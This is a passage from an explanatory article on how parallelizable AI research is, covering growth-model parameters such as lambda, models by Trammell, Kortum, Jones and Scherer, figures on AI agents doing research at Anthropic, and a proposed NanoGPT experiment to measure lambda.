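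Trammell believes parallelization technology has usually kept up with research effort. If so, historical estimates of lambda describe research below the ceiling, and even a perfect estimate would not show how high the ceiling is. In his model, the ceiling has time to rise when research effort grows slowly, which is one reason lambda might be higher over decades than over a single year, as Bloom and colleagues suspected.

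After full automation, raw effort grows with software, so the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

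Suppose each doubling of software raises the ceiling by a fixed number of doublings. Once the ceiling binds, progress accelerates only if that number times r, the returns to cognitive labour, exceeds 1. The table illustrates the boundaries between these cases using a lambda of 0.4, a beta of 0.2 and an alpha of 1, which give an r of 2.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Change in the pace of progress per doubling of software | Result |
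|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling or more | 15% faster | Explosion at the usual speed |
| 0.8 doublings | 9% faster | Slower explosion |
| 0.5 doublings | No change | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 doublings | 7% slower | Progress fades |

The boundary depends on r as well as lambda. At Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2, the ceiling has to rise by more than 0.83 of a doubling, so parallelization technology can lag only slightly.

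Historical growth rates are therefore less informative in Trammell's model only if software has improved faster than research effort has grown. An explosion is then possible, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly the ceiling rises. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, Trammell's model and the conventional one both imply that automated research on fixed inputs will not explode. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, likewise lets elasticities change over time, so progress in its models can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

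Tadepalli keeps lambda constant but assumes that the tasks AI cannot yet do limit research effort. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research effort to at most 5.9 times what humans could achieve alone, given his value for how easily researchers can substitute one task for another. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. At a lambda of 0.4, progress would be at most 2 and 11 times faster, respectively. Tadepalli's limit disappears as AI takes over the remaining tasks, whereas Trammell's applies even when AI does every task.

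### Deriving lambda from how researchers find ideas

The law of motion assumes a constant exponent without explaining it. Some growth theories instead derive the exponent from a description of how people search for ideas.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as random draws from a pool of techniques, where only the best one found so far matters. Suppose the chance that a draw beats technology level A is proportional to A^(-k). The best of D draws then rises in proportion to D^(1/k), which gives the law of motion with lambda equal to 1 and beta equal to k. Lambda is 1 because a hundred draws in one year find as good a technique, on average, as ten draws a year for ten years. The diminishing returns all appear in beta, because a better technique is harder to beat.

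Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) treats ideas as combinations of ingredients, so each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. That lets growth continue even when excellent recipes are extremely rare. If each researcher adds ingredients at a fixed rate, lambda is again 1. In the simplest versions of both theories, a million researchers make progress a million times as fast as one. This result holds only if draws take no time, never repeat one another and don't benefit from earlier results. Relaxing these assumptions lowers lambda and usually makes it vary with the size of the effort.

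Each draw takes time. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) analyses projects with many possible approaches, each unlikely to succeed, and shows that the choice of schedule can shorten the expected time to completion. The table shows a simple case in which each approach takes a month to test and has a 1 percent chance of working.

| Approaches tested at once | Expected months until one works | Lambda implied by the last tenfold increase |
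|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0 |

Nobody can finish in less than a month, so lambda falls from nearly 1 to zero as teams grow. A study of teams with 10 to 100 members would find a lambda of about 0.8 and no sign that it falls to zero in larger teams.

Duplication can have the same effect. Suppose researchers choose at random among a fixed number of equally attractive approaches, and progress depends on how many different approaches they try. With 1.6 researchers per approach, lambda is 0.4. But the researchers are already trying 80 percent of the approaches, so adding more, however many, could speed up progress by at most 25 percent.

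Duplication produces a constant lambda instead if some approaches are far more popular than others and the supply of obscure ones never runs out. For example, if an approach's popularity is inversely proportional to its rank to the power 2.5, the number of different approaches tried grows with the number of researchers to the power 0.4. About three quarters of researchers then try the single most popular approach, and a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16 times faster. So if lambda is measured at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in researchers could speed up progress 16-fold or by 25 percent. Distinguishing these cases would require data from research efforts of very different sizes.

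Learning between experiments also affects lambda. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) describes choosing a hypothesis as a prediction over a vast space of combinations. Ranking hypotheses by promise does not in itself lower lambda, because a small team would eventually work down the same list. But a small team can revise its list after each result, so the more each result changes what is worth trying next, the more a large team loses by trying everything at once.

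### How AI researchers could raise the ceiling

Trammell accepts that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the same context, and they can read one another's code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

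A jump of this kind could delay the problem for a long time. If it leaves the ceiling 100 times higher than the automated workforce needs, and each doubling of software then raises the ceiling by only half a doubling, the workforce would reach the ceiling after about 13 doublings of software. That is about halfway through three years' worth of recent AI progress, which takes 24 doublings under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions.

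AI researchers can also think faster, although this does not shorten the experiments. If a team spends three weeks on each training run and a week analysing the results, thinking 30 times as fast shortens the cycle from 28 days to about 21. The team would gain more if it also found ways to learn the same things from shorter runs.

Increasing researchers' ability may help more than increasing their number. Under the conventional model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, a forecast that converts every gain in ability into extra copies, and then applies a low lambda to those copies, understates what more able systems could achieve. By the same reasoning, a huge workforce of AI systems weaker than the best human researchers would probably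 add less than its size implies. Trammell expects that AI systems could improve their research taste (their skill at choosing what to work on) much faster than humans can.

Trammell thinks the copies' lack of variety is a severe limitation today. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so he thinks AI teams should eventually be more varied than human ones. In the example of popular and obscure approaches, lowering the exponent from 2.5 to 1.25 would raise lambda from 0.4 to 0.8.

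A single company can also assign its agents to different approaches. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) cites a finding from research on patent races that competing firms choose projects more alike than would be best for society. A developer that owns all its agents has no such reason to duplicate work.

### What the figures on working agents reveal

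According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic classified 26 percent of its AI research and development as work that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work without human involvement in any area Anthropic measured.

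There is less evidence on how much all this speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026, disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company was then observing. The reported gain was about fourfold, so the estimate implies that researchers would need to be about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up each researcher's work fivefold would be enough.

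These numbers are not enough to calculate lambda, mainly because Anthropic's staff, computing power and models all changed while the number of agents grew, so nobody can say how fast progress would have been with fewer agents. If Anthropic had 3,000 human researchers, adding 30,000 agents would raise the headcount 11-fold, and if progress had still not doubled, lambda would be below 0.29. But this calculation counts every agent as a researcher. An agent that needs close direction is not equivalent to one, and many of the 30,000 may be doing routine engineering. The estimate of progress is also at least four months older than the count of agents.

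Redwood Research's disagreement with Anthropic concerns the exponent on researchers' speed, not lambda. That exponent is 0.19 if doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain in speed, and 0.43 if it takes a fivefold gain. In models that apply lambda only to parallel copies, the exponent on speed is alpha, labour's share of research effort, so these guesses are not evidence about lambda.

A shortage of human reviewers may also make it hard to see what extra agents could achieve. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the time people needed to check it became the constraint, which Anthropic described as a case of Amdahl's law. While that lasts, adding agents will seem to accomplish little, even if their research would parallelize well. The low return could disappear if AI systems became reliable enough to check the code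 themselves.

Data from public software projects are more detailed but do not measure lambda. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in which AI judges estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the contributors' working days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. This suggests that AI now lets some engineers do more in a day than a person could do alone. The analysis does not show how output changes when the number of agents doubles, or how much progress the additional code produces.

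### An experiment that could measure lambda

Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how parallelizable AI research is. He proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT (a small language model) cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each population makes in a fixed period. Such a test could show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

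Every population should start from the same code, so that all face equally hard problems at first. But the larger populations will reach harder problems sooner during the test. Suppose lambda is 0.4, beta is 5, and one group of agents improves the software by 5 percent. A group 100 times as large would improve it by about 22 percent in the same time, and comparing the two growth rates would give a lambda of 0.31 instead of 0.4.

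Measuring how long each population takes to reach the same milestone avoids this error. Under the law of motion, the time to get from one level of technology to another is proportional to E^(-lambda), whatever beta is. The table shows made-up results from such a test, with a 10 percent cut in training cost as the milestone.

| Agents | Hours to reach the milestone | Lambda implied by the last tenfold increase |
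|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | – |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 0.02 |

If lambda were constant, the last column would show the same value in every row. In this example the value falls, so anyone who extrapolated from the first two groups would expect 10,000 agents to finish in about 6 hours, when they take 24.

Each group would have to repeat the test several times, because a lucky discovery can greatly shorten a single run. If the times typically varied by about 30 percent between repeats, five repeats per group would be enough to estimate lambda to within about 0.08 for each tenfold step, and so to distinguish 0.2 from 0.4. The agents' thinking would use little computing power, though their experiments would probably use far more. At 500,000 tokens per agent every eight hours, 10,000 agents working around the clock for a week would write about 100 billion tokens,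 or 1 percent of what OpenAI can generate in a day.

The budget for experiments should vary too. If it grows in proportion to the number of agents, the test measures lambda for labour and computing power together. If it stays fixed, the test measures alpha × lambda, the effect of extra labour alone. Dividing the second result by the first gives alpha. Some groups could work in isolation while others share a log of results, to measure how much duplication the log prevents. Other groups could run the same number of agents at a higher speed, to test whether speed should have the same exponent as the number of agents.

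NanoGPT could make AI research look more parallelizable than it is, because experiments on a small model finish quickly. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on crash programmes to build advanced AI, notes that extra resources speed up a project more when researchers can test ideas quickly, and less when they must solve known sub-problems in sequence. Programmers have also published many ways to train NanoGPT faster, so agents may recall solutions instead of discovering them. An unpublished problem with slower experiments would be a harder and more realistic test.

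Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests a cheaper check using the published history of NanoGPT improvements. If each improvement works equally well without the others, different researchers could have found them all at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, so a larger workforce would have saved less time.
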